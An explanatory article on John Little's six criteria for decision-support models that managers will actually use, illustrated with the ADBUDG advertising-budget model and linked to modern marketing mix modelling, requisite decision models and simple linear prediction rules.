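# Design criteria for decision-support models that keep the human in control: simplicity, robustness, controllability and adaptiveness

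## Why managers ignored models, and Little's six criteria

A decision-support model calculates the likely results of possible choices and leaves the choice to a person. Companies use such models to set advertising budgets, plan refinery operations and decide how much stock to hold. In *Models and Managers*, John D. C. Little (1970), an operations researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that managers ignored most of the models that researchers built for them. He set out six criteria that a model should meet if a manager is to use it: simplicity, robustness, ease of control, adaptiveness, completeness on the issues that matter, and ease of communication between model and user. He called a model that meets them a decision calculus. The criteria grew out of marketing, but Feinberg, Hauser and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Legacy of John Little for Marketing Science*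 that they apply equally to machine learning and large language models.

### The parts of a model

Suppose a baker is deciding how many leaflets to hand out next week. Each thousand leaflets costs $50, and each extra customer brings $3 of profit. She expects the first thousand to bring 40 extra customers, the second thousand 20 more and the third only 10, because more of the leaflets reach people who already have one. On these figures, she gains $70 from 1,000 leaflets, $80 from 2,000 and $60 from 3,000.

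This is already a small decision-support model. The number of leaflets, their cost and the profit per customer are its inputs, and the gain is its output. The link between leaflets and customers is a response function, a curve that gives the result expected from each level of effort. With n standing for thousands of leaflets, hers is

extra customers = 80 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The numbers 80 and 0.5 are parameters, which fix the shape and position of the curve. The 80 is the most extra customers that any quantity of leaflets could bring, and the 0.5 means that each further thousand leaflets closes half of the remaining gap to that ceiling. Calibration means choosing the parameters so that the curve fits what she knows. She could calibrate from records of past weeks. If she has none, she has to use her own judgment, and the number she supplies is a subjective input. That number can change her decision,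 because if the ceiling is really 160 customers, the best of her options is 3,000 leaflets rather than 2,000.

She still makes the decision. If she knows that rain is coming, she can override the calculation and print 1,000. Little's later marketing model *BRANDAID* (1975) has the same parts on a larger scale, with separate submodels for advertising, promotion, price, salesmen and retail distribution.

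### Operations research and its missing users

Operations research, which overlaps heavily with management science, applies mathematics and scientific method to the running of organisations. It began as military work in the Second World War. Gass and Assad (2011), in *History of Operations Research*, relate that senior scientists left that work convinced it would also serve business and government. Companies in Britain and the United States soon formed their own operations research groups, and the American professional society dates from 1952. By 1955, the oil company Esso was using linear programming in the daily operation of its refineries, according to INFORMS's *Time Line for Operations Research, On the Occasion of OR's 50th Anniversary* (2002). Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under a set of straight-line constraints.

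Little (2004), in *Comments on "Models and Managers"*, recalled that in the 1960s many of the field's newer researchers wanted to develop theory. The journals printed more pages, but a smaller share of the papers reported work that anyone had put into practice, and the consulting groups inside industry dwindled. Little spent those years building marketing models in several large companies. He later called his 1970 article a protest paper. It opens, "The big problem with management science models is that managers practically never use them."

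*A Clinical Approach to the Implementation of OR/MS/MIS Projects* (Keen, 1975) collected several counts of the literature from the period, which also suggest that models were seldom used. A 1964 review of six years of the journal *Operations Research Quarterly* found virtually no evidence that anyone had used the models in it. A 1968 literature search found that 15 of 750 articles concentrated on putting models into use, and a count of 150 applications articles in *Management Science* from 1971 to 1973 found that 3 percent represented implementation. I would not rely heavily on these figures, since they measure what people published, which may differ from what managers used.

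A company has few reasons to write up the tenth use of a model that already works, and Little noted in 2004 that normally only the first applications of new ideas went to journals.

There were also large exceptions. Oil companies developed and applied mathematical programming for decades from the 1940s, as *A History of Mathematical Programming in the Petroleum Industry* records. *A Survey of MS/OR Surveys* (1989) reviewed thirty years of questionnaires and found extensive use, though only in firms of about Fortune 500 size. "Practically never" is therefore too strong for the field as a whole, but it fits better the case Little knew at first hand, that of a marketing manager setting a budget.

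### Four obstacles

*Models and managers* (Little, 1969), the working paper behind the article, gives four reasons why managers ignored models.

Good models were scarce. Managers need a model that includes the things they can change, such as price or advertising, and many published models left these out. The baker can't use a forecast that only extends last year's sales to compare 1,000 leaflets with 2,000.

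Good parameters were even scarcer. Estimating them took data, skilled people and usually a lot of money. A baker who has never handed out more than 1,000 leaflets has no record of what 3,000 would do. Similarly, a company that has held its advertising steady for years can't tell from its records what a change would do.

Managers also rejected models because they did not understand them, which Little thought reasonable. Managers are responsible for the results, so they tend to prefer a rough analysis they can follow to a complex one with half-hidden assumptions and obscure statistics. In Little's account, a manager who lacks the training to take the model apart typically looks for a flaw, usually something the researcher left out, and uses it to postpone the model indefinitely. The researcher concludes that the model was incomplete and makes it more complicated, and so probably harder to understand.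 Meanwhile, the manager keeps using an intuitive model far simpler than the one he rejected.

A model that managers don't understand can do damage even after a company adopts it. Ackoff (1967), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, describes a company division that had spent about $2 million on equipment for a computerized stock-control system and wanted to replace it with equipment costing several times as much. Ackoff asked for a list of about thirty parts whose stock had been above the permitted maximum when the system was installed, and began plotting their levels from old daily reports. The computer had reordered the first part as soon as its stock fell to the maximum. The system's designer said Ackoff had been lucky to find a rare error, but the same thing had happened with more than half of the parts on the list, because the program confused the maximum stock level with the reorder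 level. By Ackoff's rough calculation, the system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the hand-run system it had replaced. The managers had not asked Ackoff's simple questions because they felt incompetent to do so.

The remaining obstacle Little identified was that most models were incomplete. Researchers often left out an important aspect of a problem because they had no credible measurement of it. This is dangerous when someone uses the model to find the best choice. Suppose the baker's model has no ceiling, so that every thousand leaflets brings 40 more customers. Each thousand then earns $120 and costs $50, so the best number of leaflets is infinite. Some researchers responded by refusing to optimize at all. Little accepted this in some cases, but he pointed out that managers still want to compare plans, which is a rudimentary form of optimization.

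Little recognized that he was criticizing models both for being too complex and for leaving too much out. He hoped for simple structures that could include many phenomena.

### The model as an extension of the manager's thinking

Little's view of what a model is for came from watching people use one. In the working paper, he retells a conversation from an oil company's study of its own refinery scheduling. An analyst at one refinery said that he ran the mathematical program regularly but that the refinery did not implement the results. When the interviewer suggested that he might as well stop, the analyst objected that the plant manager, who was responsible for an installation worth millions of dollars, would study the runs, think about them and send him back for more until the manager had gathered enough courage to make a decision.

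Little counted this refinery's model as used, even though strictly speaking nobody used it. He did so because he had seen much the same thing with MEDIAC, a model for planning advertising schedules that he had developed with Leonard Lodish. To prepare the inputs, a MEDIAC user thinks about the problem, looks up numbers and estimates several quantities by judgment. The computer then produces a schedule, which the user compares with what he expected. The two often differ, sometimes widely, and he wants to know why. He inspects the inputs, thinks about how the model works and varies one number at a time to see which drives the result. He may find a mistake, change an estimate or restate the problem. But if he prepared the inputs carefully, he usually comes to accept the reasons for the surprising schedule, and in doing so learns about his own problem, because he sees the combined effect of estimates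 he already knew.

Little called this an updating of the user's intuition. The user stays in charge and demands explanations from the model as he might from a subordinate. Little therefore advised in the 1970 article, in a passage that Feinberg and colleagues quote, making the model the manager's own, "an extension of" his ability to think about and analyze his operation. Little's evidence that users learn this way, rather than just altering the inputs until they like the schedule, was his own impression of the people he worked with.

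### The six criteria

A decision calculus, in the 1970 definition, is a set of numerical procedures for processing data and judgments to assist a manager's decisions. The word "judgments" matters, because it admits numbers that no one has measured. Little asked that such a model be:

1. Simple, meaning easy to understand. The builder puts in the important phenomena and leaves out the unimportant ones, so that the manager does not meet a black box and fall back on guesswork about one variable at a time.

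2. Robust, meaning hard to get absurd answers from. The structure itself should hold answers within a sensible range, which guards against results like the baker's infinite leaflets. (Statisticians and computer scientists use the word in other senses.)

3. Easy to control, meaning that the user knows what inputs would produce a given output. Little suspected that a manager who could not control a model would refuse to use it, for fear that it would commit him to actions he did not believe in.

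4. Adaptive, meaning that the user can adjust the model as new information arrives. This applies above all to the parameters, and to some extent to the structure. The failure to avoid here is complacency, the assumption that the market will stay as it was when someone built the model.

5. Complete on important issues, meaning that important phenomena go in even if their effects have to be estimated by judgment. Otherwise the model covers only what someone happened to measure.

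6. Easy to communicate with, meaning that the manager can change inputs quickly and can obtain and understand the outputs. Inputs should be in the manager's own language, without coefficients that have no practical meaning to him. Slow or obscure exchanges break off the process of question and answer by which he learns.

Speed was still an issue in 1969 because many users handed punched cards to a computer operator and waited for the results. Time-sharing, which let several people use one computer from their own terminals, was only starting to spread. Some managers told Little that a decision they made once a year hardly needed an answer in ten seconds. He replied that almost nobody decides after the first run, so the delay that matters is how long users wait before they can take the next step in their thinking.

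### A prescription from practice

Little proposed the criteria in 1970 after a few years of work with marketing managers and "some degree of success"; he did not derive them from an experiment. He called the paper partly a progress report and partly "a prescription for improvement". Some academics wanted to dismiss the work with managers as consulting. Little answered that consulting was how he and his colleagues knew that the models worked.

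The record was still thin when the working paper was written. Three product managers at two companies were trying out ADBUDG, an advertising-budget model built to the criteria. All three were keen. One came to understand the work very well and supplied ideas for the model, and another spent considerable time with a colleague on an application that affected the company's operations. The third was struggling with a budget when Little's group arrived. A few hurried runs influenced his recommendations, but Little did not think the manager had made the model his own. There was no comparison group of managers working without a model, or with one that broke the criteria.

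It is unclear whether the design of the models was the main reason managers ignored them. Keen describes Ginzberg's review of 14 studies on the causes of successful implementation. The studies listed 140 factors in total, 102 of which appeared in only one study. The complexity of techniques and models appeared in four studies, which lends some support to the demand for simplicity. Well-defined, measurable objectives also appeared in four. Support from top management was the most common factor, appearing in five, and a model can meet all six of Little's criteria without it.

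Later testimony from practitioners is favourable, but it has the same weakness as Little's own. Levasseur (2015), in *People Skills*, recalls helping the brand manager of Oreo cookies at Nabisco to use one of the BRANDAID models, and reports that the manager took to it just as Little would have predicted. Levasseur attributes this partly to the quality of the models and partly to Little's practice of involving managers in building them, since people resist a change less when they have helped shape it. But involvement could win managers over even to a badly designed model, so a consultant who both follows the criteria and involves the manager cannot tell which of the two led the manager to accept the model.

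## ADBUDG, an advertising model built to the criteria

Little illustrated the criteria with ADBUDG, a model that relates a brand's advertising budget to its market share and profit. It is meant for a product manager, who is responsible for one brand's results. Little and his colleagues first built a version with not much more than a curve linking advertising to market share, which they used to demonstrate the idea. They then added the passage of time in ADBUDG II, the version the three product managers were trying out in 1969. The worked example uses Groovy, an invented brand of molasses that has 1.86 percent of its market and spends $486,000 a quarter on advertising.

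### Four answers and a curve

The model treats a brand's sales as the sales of the product class (here, all molasses) multiplied by the brand's share. Little chose this split partly because marketing people already think that way. The model then needs a response function for share.

To get one, the program asks the manager to imagine two consecutive quarters, A and B, without seasonal swings, trends or promotions. In quarter A, Groovy spends its present budget and has its present share of 1.86 percent. The manager then estimates its share in quarter B under three conditions:

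- With no advertising in quarter B, 1.77 percent. This is the minimum, or min.
- With so much advertising that more would have no effect, 2.25 percent. This is the maximum, or max.
- With 50 percent more advertising than in quarter A, 1.95 percent.

These answers and the present share give four points, and the program draws a smooth curve through them:

share = min + (max − min) × aᵍ / (d + aᵍ)

Here a is advertising relative to the present budget, so a is 1 now and 1.5 after a 50 percent increase. The fraction is how far the brand gets from min to max, and it rises from 0 with no advertising toward 1 as advertising grows. The parameters d and g would mean nothing to most managers, so the program calculates them from the answers.

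At the present budget a is 1, and the fraction is 1 / (d + 1). Groovy's present share is 0.09 points above the minimum, and the whole range is 0.48 points, so the brand has covered 0.1875 of the distance. Therefore

1 / (d + 1) = 0.1875, which gives d = 4.33

With 50 percent more advertising the share is 0.18 points above the minimum, or 0.375 of the distance. Therefore

1.5ᵍ / (4.33 + 1.5ᵍ) = 0.375, which gives 1.5ᵍ = 2.6 and g = log 2.6 / log 1.5 = 2.36

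The program prints the same two constants, to three decimals, in its output for Groovy.

Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn note in *Response Modeling* that the curve is S-shaped when the exponent g is above 1, so returns to advertising first rise and then fall. Below 1 the curve is concave, so each further dollar adds less than the one before. Groovy's curve has to be S-shaped because the present $486,000 holds the share 0.09 points above the minimum, and the manager thinks that only $243,000 more would add another 0.09 points. If he had answered 1.89 percent instead of 1.95, the curve would have been concave, so a small error in one answer can change the curve's shape.

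Lilien and colleagues give a later version of the questions, with an added one about the effect of halving the advertising. In their example, a manager sells 25 units per person at the present budget. He expects 5 with no advertising, 31 with 50 percent more and 40 at saturation. A curve through those four points predicts 14.2 units at half the budget, compared with his own estimate of 13. The added question provides a check on the curve, since the other four answers are all used to fit it.

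### Carry-over between quarters

The curve so far covers one quarter. But customers whom Groovy wins in the spring may still be buying in the autumn, and marketing researchers call such lasting effects carry-over. Little assumed that without advertising a brand loses a constant percentage of its share each quarter. The manager has already supplied that percentage, since he expects the share to fall from 1.86 to 1.77 percent in one quarter without advertising:

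decay = 1.77 / 1.86 = 0.952

The name is slightly confusing because 0.952 is the proportion that remains. A second quarter without advertising would leave 1.68 percent, and a third would leave 1.60 percent.

The program also asks where the share would end up if the advertising never came back. The manager answered zero, so the whole share decays. With that answer, the model becomes

share = 0.952 × last quarter's share + (max − min) × aᵍ / (d + aᵍ)

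At the present budget the first term is 1.77 and the second is 0.09, so the share stays at 1.86. Groovy's advertising just replaces what the brand would otherwise lose.

The answer about the long run matters a great deal. If Groovy permanently raised its advertising by 50 percent, the second term would be 0.18 every quarter, and the share would climb until the brand also lost 0.18 points a quarter, which happens at 3.72 percent. The manager's answers therefore imply that the increase would eventually double the brand's share, though it would take three and a half years to get halfway there. If he thinks a loyal core of customers would keep the share at 1.5 percent without any advertising, then only the part above 1.5 decays. The proportion remaining each quarter is (1.77 − 1.5) / (1.86 − 1.5) = 0.75, and the permanent increase takes the share to only 2.22 percent, even though both versions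 pass through exactly the same four points.

### Does 50 percent more advertising pay?

If the manager increases advertising by 50 percent for a single quarter, the increase costs $243,000 and adds 0.09 points of share. The product class sells 290 million units a quarter, so Groovy sells 261,000 more units. Each unit contributes $0.68 to profit before advertising, so the extra sales contribute about $177,000, and the brand is $66,000 worse off at the end of the quarter.

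Carry-over makes the advertising increase profitable. Advertising returns to its usual level in the next quarter, but 95.2 percent of the extra share remains and brings in $169,000. The following two quarters bring in $161,000 and $153,000. The total over four quarters is about $660,000, ignoring seasonality, and the increase pays for itself before the end of the second quarter. With a loyal core of 1.5 percent, the total falls to about $485,000, still twice the cost.

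The same arithmetic gives the effect of other budgets. In each row, Groovy changes its budget for one quarter and then goes back to $486,000. The profit is compared with what Groovy would earn if it never changed the budget.

| Budget for the quarter | Share in that quarter | Change in profit, that quarter | Change in profit, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77% | +$309,000 | −$174,000 |
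| $243,000 | 1.79% | +$106,000 | −$265,000 |
| $486,000 (present) | 1.86% | 0 | 0 |
| $729,000 | 1.95% | −$66,000 | +$417,000 |
| $972,000 | 2.03% | −$151,000 | +$761,000 |

A manager judged on this quarter's profit would do best to stop advertising. Over four quarters, stopping loses money, and doubling the budget looks like the best option in the table.

Halving the budget loses more over four quarters than cutting it to nothing because the response curve is S-shaped. Spending only $243,000 on advertising gets Groovy almost no share for the money.

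The present budget also lies on the lower part of the S, where returns are still rising. The curve starts to flatten at about $616,000. Berger and Weinberg, in *Concave or S-Shaped Sales Response to Advertising*, point out that the budget that maximizes profit must lie on a concave part of the curve. Where returns are rising, the next dollar earns more than the last one did, so if the last was worth spending, the next one is too. By the manager's own answers, then, $486,000 can't be the best budget. (Spending nothing can still be the best choice, as it is here when only one quarter counts.)

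It is much less certain how far he should raise the budget. On this curve, the best budget for the single quarter is about three times the present one, but that result depends heavily on his guess about saturation, a level of advertising Groovy may never have come near. A modest increase has better support because it stays within the range covered by his estimate for 50 percent more advertising.

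### A session at the terminal

The manager works at a terminal connected to a time-shared computer. The manager first chooses the full or short form of the questions, then enters new data or loads a saved file. The program asks for the brand's name, the number of periods (up to eight), their length and the area. It then asks about quarters A and B, in words close to those above, and requests a few facts about the brand, such as its price, contribution per unit and unit of sale ("hogsheads" for Groovy).

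The remaining questions are about what changes over the year. Most need only a yes or no, and when the answer is no, the program copies the standard figure into every quarter. Groovy's manager says sales of molasses are seasonal and enters four index numbers, from 0.943 in the first quarter to 1.065 in the third. He expects something other than advertising to raise the brand's share by 3 percent in the second quarter, so he enters 1.03. Media efficiency, the effectiveness of the copy (the advertisements' content), contribution and price do not vary. Finally, he enters the advertising he plans for each quarter.

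A menu then lets him save, print or change the data, ask for output, or start again. Some of the output for Groovy is as follows:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $486,000 | $606,000 | $876,000 | $414,000 |
| Market share | 1.860% | 1.961% | 2.043% | 2.009% |
| Brand sales (million units) | 5.09 | 5.76 | 6.31 | 5.59 |
| Profit after advertising ($ million) | 2.97 | 3.31 | 3.41 | 3.39 |
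| Slope | 1.634 | 1.169 | 0.241 | −0.379 |

In the second quarter, a is 606,000 / 486,000, or 1.247, and the advertising term comes to 0.134 points. Adding the 1.77 points that remain from the first quarter gives 1.904, and multiplying by 1.03 gives the printed 1.961. The program carries the 1.904 forward to the third quarter, not the 1.961, so a gain from advertising lasts while a gain from a promotion disappears when the promotion ends. A manager who disagrees with this assumption can enter a higher index for the later quarters.

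The plan earns $13.1 million after advertising over the year. On the same formulas, holding advertising at $486,000 throughout would earn about $320,000 less.

The last row of the table, the slope, shows the manager whether to raise or lower advertising in each quarter. Little expected users to ask how they should change advertising to increase profit, and he took profit to mean the total up to the end of the last period. The slope is the change in that total for each extra dollar of advertising in a given quarter, after subtracting the dollar spent. Another dollar in the first quarter would therefore raise total profit by $1.63, while another dollar in the fourth would lower it by 38 cents.

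Cutting fourth-quarter advertising because of that last figure would be a mistake. The calculation stops at the end of the year, so it counts only one quarter of earnings from a dollar spent in the fourth quarter. If the manager counted three more quarters with the same seasonal pattern, the dollar would gain nearly $1.40. He can do this by asking for eight periods instead of four, but he has to know that the year-end cutoff makes the slope negative.

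### Where each criterion appears in the design

The model is simple because it has one curve for share, one rule for carry-over and a few multiplications. It has no separate equations for competitors. In Little's view, four numbers were about as many as anyone could then supply about the response to advertising.

Completeness comes mostly from the index numbers. A manager who wants to include promotions, price, packaging or competitors' actions estimates the effect of each on the brand's share for each quarter and multiplies the estimates. In one of Little's illustrations, indexes of 1.10 for a promotion, 1.05 for new packaging and 0.98 for competitors' actions combine to 1.132, a gain of about 13 percent. The model doesn't explain why the packaging should add 5 percent. But Little observed that a manager who plans a promotion already expects something from it, and to use the index he only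 has to write that expectation down as a number.

The model also adjusts advertising dollars, multiplying them by indices of media efficiency and copy effectiveness before they enter the curve. Both indices are 1.0 in the standard case. Copy that is 10 percent more effective thus has the same effect as 10 percent more money. Managers can set the indices by judgment, though Little considered copy tests and audience data much better.

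The model relies on the minimum and maximum for robustness. The advertising term can't add more than 0.48 points in a quarter, however large the budget, so the program can't recommend infinite spending, as it could if the response were a straight line.

A manager can control the model because his four answers, as long as they are in a sensible order, determine exactly one curve. If he finds the predicted gain from extra advertising too large, he can lower his answer for 50 percent more advertising, and he knows which way the result will move. The same property lets him work back from a result to the inputs, which can be dangerous.

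The model is adaptive because the manager can call up the saved file, change a number and run it again, for example when revising the brand's plan after a quarter's results. Little was also willing to change the model's structure, and said this particular curve should be replaced if the product manager wanted a different one.

ADBUDG is easy to communicate with because the manager enters shares, dollars and units, and never has to type d, g or the decay constant. The program prints those at the end of the output for anyone who wants them. Little also provided a search option that reruns the model for a series of values of any input, so a manager can try six budgets without making six separate requests.

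### The same curve in current software

Groovy's manager answered from judgment because he had nothing better. According to Feinberg and colleagues, Little wanted hard data to replace such judgments as soon as it became available, and companies now have far more of it. They use it in marketing mix models, which estimate what each kind of advertising brings in, based on records of spending and sales. Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina (2024) note in *Your MMM is Broken* that the ADBUDG function is the same as the Hill function, a curve known from pharmacology, and that Google's Meridian and Meta's Robyn, two free programs for building such models, use it.

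The main difference is that companies now find the parameters with statistical software, which looks for the values that best fit past sales. These values can be hard to determine. Dew and colleagues point out that different combinations of the Hill parameters can give practically the same curve, especially over a limited range of spending. They also show that a curved response can be indistinguishable from a straight-line response whose strength changes over time. This matters for the budget because a company should find the best spending level and stay there if the curve is fixed, but keep adjusting if the response changes.

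Carry-over is also still in use, though often at a different step in the calculation. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (Chen and Lim, 2026) uses a common version that adds a fading part of past advertising to the current quarter's before applying the Hill curve. Two heavy quarters in a row therefore push a brand towards saturation. In ADBUDG, each quarter's advertising goes through the curve separately and only the resulting share carries over, so the second heavy quarter adds as many points as the first.

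Chen and Lim tested whether the model that best predicts sales also best estimates what advertising earns. They generated artificial sales data, so that they knew the true returns, and fitted four versions of the model. In one typical case where the two measures disagreed, two versions predicted sales almost equally well, but the slightly better predictor misjudged returns by 18 percent on average, against 12 percent for the other. When the sales data were very noisy, the version that best predicted sales also best estimated returns in only about half of the datasets. That share fell to about a third when every version had the wrong form of carry-over.

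So more data does not remove the need for something like the manager's answers. Both papers recommend experiments, in which a company changes its advertising and measures what happens. For example, a company can answer one of the ADBUDG questions directly by raising advertising by 50 percent in a few regions for a quarter and comparing sales there with sales elsewhere. One of the companies that tried ADBUDG in 1969 had no tests of different spending levels to draw on, and Little reported that working with the model had led the company to seriously consider running them.

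## Simplicity against completeness: what to leave in the model

Groovy's manager could fairly complain that ADBUDG has no equation for how competitors respond to his advertising or for how shops decide how much molasses to stock. A researcher could add both, but each new factor gives the manager more to understand. If each factor's response function requires four answers, five factors need 20 answers and ten need 40. The number of possible interactions grows faster, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. When the larger model gives a surprising result, the manager has far more possible causes to check.

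In 1969, Little accepted that completeness conflicts with simplicity. He thought his profession pushed models towards complexity because operations researchers enjoyed telling model builders what they had left out. This objection is easy to make because every model leaves something out, and the critic doesn't have to show that the missing factor would change anyone's decision.

### Which factors matter

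Looking back in 2004, Little wrote that decision calculus differed from earlier practice mainly in its drive for completeness on important issues. He added that combining this drive with the goal of simplicity means leaving out unimportant issues. Feinberg and colleagues read the criteria the same way. For example, the builder should include differences between customers if they are relevant, but not if they only obscure the main effects.

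One way to judge whether a factor is important is to check whether it would change the choice. The baker, for example, might wonder whether her leaflet model needs a term for rain. If rain cuts the number of extra customers by 10 percent, her gains from 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 leaflets fall from $70, $80 and $60 to $58, $62 and $39, and 2,000 is still the best of the three. If rain halves the number, she gains $10 from 1,000 leaflets and loses money on the larger quantities. Her choice changes once rain cuts the number by more than about 17 percent, so she can leave rain out unless she thinks its effect could be that large.

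This test can mislead her if she applies it to one factor at a time. If roadworks also cut the response by 10 percent, they would not change her choice on their own either. But rain and roadworks together would leave 81 percent of the customers, and 1,000 leaflets would then be slightly better than 2,000.

Little was uncomfortable with the phrase "model validation", because validity means truth and he knew that his model was false. Instead, he compared a model with whatever the manager had at the time, which was usually just an extrapolation of past sales. By that standard, an omission is a reason to reject a model only if it makes the model worse than the manager's existing method.

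Completeness also makes a model harder to check. Because managers can fill gaps in the data with their own judgments, Little's models tended to contain more parameters than the data could determine. He conceded that such a model fits the past easily, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. For example, Groovy's manager can draw any advertising curve and still make ADBUDG reproduce any year's market shares exactly by choosing its four quarterly index numbers.

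### Starting small

Little advised builders to resist detail at least until people had shown they could understand and use fairly simple models. He preferred to lead users through a sequence of models of growing scope. His group did this with the two versions of ADBUDG and planned BRANDAID as the next step. Glen Urban did the same with SPRINTER, a model for launching new products. In Little's experience with a few keen users, people who had learned a simple model usually began to ask for the same considerations that the more advanced one included.

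*BRANDAID* builds this growth into the structure of the model. It is modular, so a company can add or delete individual decision areas at will. The model starts from a reference level of sales and multiplies it by an index for each area:

sales = reference sales × advertising index × promotion index × price index × …

As in ADBUDG, an index of 1 means no change, so setting an area's index to 1 is the same as leaving it out. Suppose a brand's reference sales are 20 million units and the advertising submodel gives an index of 1.04. With everything else left out, the model predicts 20.8 million. The manager then plans a promotion that he expects to add 10 percent, enters 1.10 and gets 22.9 million. If promotions become a regular concern, he can replace his 1.10 with a submodel that calculates the index from the details of the offer. He can do this without changing the advertising submodel, and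 can calibrate the new submodel separately, starting from judgment.

Multiplying the effects is itself a simplification, because it assumes that advertising raises sales by the same percentage whether or not there is a promotion. If the advertisements announce the promotion, each may make the other more effective, and the builder then has to add a term that links the two. Every such link makes it harder to remove one part of the model without having to change the rest.

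Builders of simulation models give similar advice. Pidd (1996), in *Five Simple Principles of Modelling*, recommends starting with assumptions that are too simple and adding complications only as they become necessary. One of his examples is a model of how much of a runway pilots can see through broken cloud. The builder can first treat each cloud as a circular disk, because the geometry of circles is well understood, and then compare the model's prediction with what an aircraft's crew could see when flying past under known cloud conditions. If the disks are too crude, overlapping circles make a more realistic cloud and keep the geometry manageable. Pidd also repeats the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's warning that "grandiose models" are hard to validate, calibrate and explain, and that several smaller ones may serve better.

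Pidd gives a theoretical reason why a simple model can be enough. A principle from cybernetics, the science of control, holds that a controller must be able to match the variety of conditions in whatever it controls. If a furnace can get too cold as well as too hot, its controller has to detect and respond to both. Pidd argues that the model and its user together have to match that variety, so the model need not be as complicated as the business it describes. He condenses this into the advice to "model simple, think complicated". The baker who hears that rain is coming supplies information that her model lacks.

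A model that acts without a user therefore has to contain all the necessary variety itself. The operations researcher Marshall Fisher described much the same division in an email that Little printed in 2004. Fisher had worked on software that scheduled deliveries overnight and software that set reorder points for millions of combinations of shop and product. Both needed very accurate models, but once validated they could run as black boxes. Where a manager made the decision, Fisher had found that simplicity and transparency beat complex optimization "every time". Most of his failures had come from giving managers sophisticated models that they could not follow. Sometimes users grew tired of tending a simple model after a while, and by then they understood what they wanted well enough to hand the task to an automated one.

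### When to stop adding

A modeller who starts small still has to decide when the model is big enough. The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips describes a case from the start of the 1980s that led him to an answer in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025). A British manufacturer made 70 percent of its revenue from a product that had nearly killed one user. The managing director wanted a safer design and feared that the government might ban the old one. Over 11 months, the board heard several presentations and rejected any change.

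Phillips interviewed the managers involved and drew a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and uncertain event. It began with the choice between the old and new designs. The uncertain events included when competing technology would become a threat, when the company's own new technology would be ready and how well the new product would sell. The managing director saw the draft and remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added an event for that to the new-design side only. The finished tree had 20 paths for the new product and 30 for the old.

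The new design had the higher expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. At the next board meeting, several directors disputed the probabilities and financial figures, and a portable computer recalculated the tree with their numbers. *Requisite decision modelling*, Phillips's original 1982 account, describes how the assumptions grew more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead. That required changing three assumptions at once, and no director believed all three changes. The board approved the new design at that meeting, even though its members still disagreed about the numbers.

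Phillips called a model requisite if its form and content are sufficient to resolve the problem. *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984) gives a stopping rule. The people who own the problem look at the current results and use any unease they feel to decide what to add next. They also vary the inputs, and the model is requisite when this produces no new intuitions.

Phillips later added a second sign, that the person accountable for the decision no longer feels uneasy about what to do. He took it from Robb Wilmot, the head of the computer company ICL, who had to allocate £200 million to developing alternatives to mainframes. Wilmot changed one assumption after another in a model his managers had helped to build, then suddenly told Phillips to close the computer because he knew what to do.

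The rule keeps the model from growing just because someone can name another factor. However, both of its signs depend on what the participants think and feel. A requisite model represents what the group understands, so a danger that nobody in the group knows about will cause no unease and produce no intuitions. People can also run out of ideas because they are tired, or feel reassured by a model that is wrong. Phillips still doesn't know what Wilmot decided, so the case can't show that the decision was a good one. The board's result has firmer support, because the directors knew which assumptions would have to change before the old product became the better choice.

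Other writers add tests that do not depend on how the participants feel. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, asks whether the cost of developing and using the model is proportionate to the stakes, and whether the decisions it points to are correct. Pidd would stop collecting data when the cost outweighs the benefit. These tests are harder to apply because a builder can rarely tell how useful another factor will be before adding it.

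### What simplicity costs in accuracy

A model can satisfy everyone involved and still predict badly. Psychologists have long compared the accuracy of simple rules with that of experts. Nextgov's *Models, models everywhere* (2014) describes an early comparison by the University of Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 set the forecasts of experts against those of simple statistical models. The models used only a fraction of the information available to the experts but were almost always more accurate.

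Those models still needed data to set their weights. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a rule can do well without this step. A linear rule multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Regression, the standard statistical method, sets the weights to best fit past cases. Dawes also tried giving every factor the same weight, after putting them all on a common scale and making sure that a higher number always pointed to the same outcome. The table gives some of the correlations he reported between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The regression figures are for cases not used to set the weights.

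| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three rows and beat regression in two. In the diagnosis study, which had 861 patients, regression probably had enough cases to find better weights. With fewer cases, it picks up accidents of the sample. (The Oregon figures cover only students whom the department had admitted, which tends to lower all the correlations in that row.)

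Equal weights do well partly because the exact weights often make little difference. Suppose the right weights for two factors are w₁ and w₂, and the factors have a correlation of r with each other. With both factors on a common scale, the correlation between the correctly weighted score and the equal-weight score is

(w₁ + w₂) × √(1 + r) / √(2 × (w₁² + w₂² + 2 × w₁ × w₂ × r))

If one factor should have twice the weight of the other and the correlation between them, r, is 0.5, a score that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.98 with the correctly weighted score, so the two scores rank people in almost the same order. If r is −0.5, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.87.

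Dawes's results suggest that a builder should worry more about choosing the right factors than about weighting them precisely. But these results apply to rules that rank cases, such as an equal-weight score that puts one applicant ahead of another. Groovy's manager has to know how much profit another dollar of advertising will bring, so he needs the size of the response to advertising and the shape of the response curve.

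Jung, Concannon, Shroff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Rules to Guide Expert Classifications*, turned the idea into a method they call select-regress-and-round. The builder selects a few factors that predict well and runs a regression on them to get weights. The builder then rescales and rounds the weights to small whole numbers, so someone can work out the score in their head. If the regression gives weights of 1.7 and −0.6 and the largest weight allowed is 3, the builder multiplies both by 3/1.7 and rounds to get 3 and −1.

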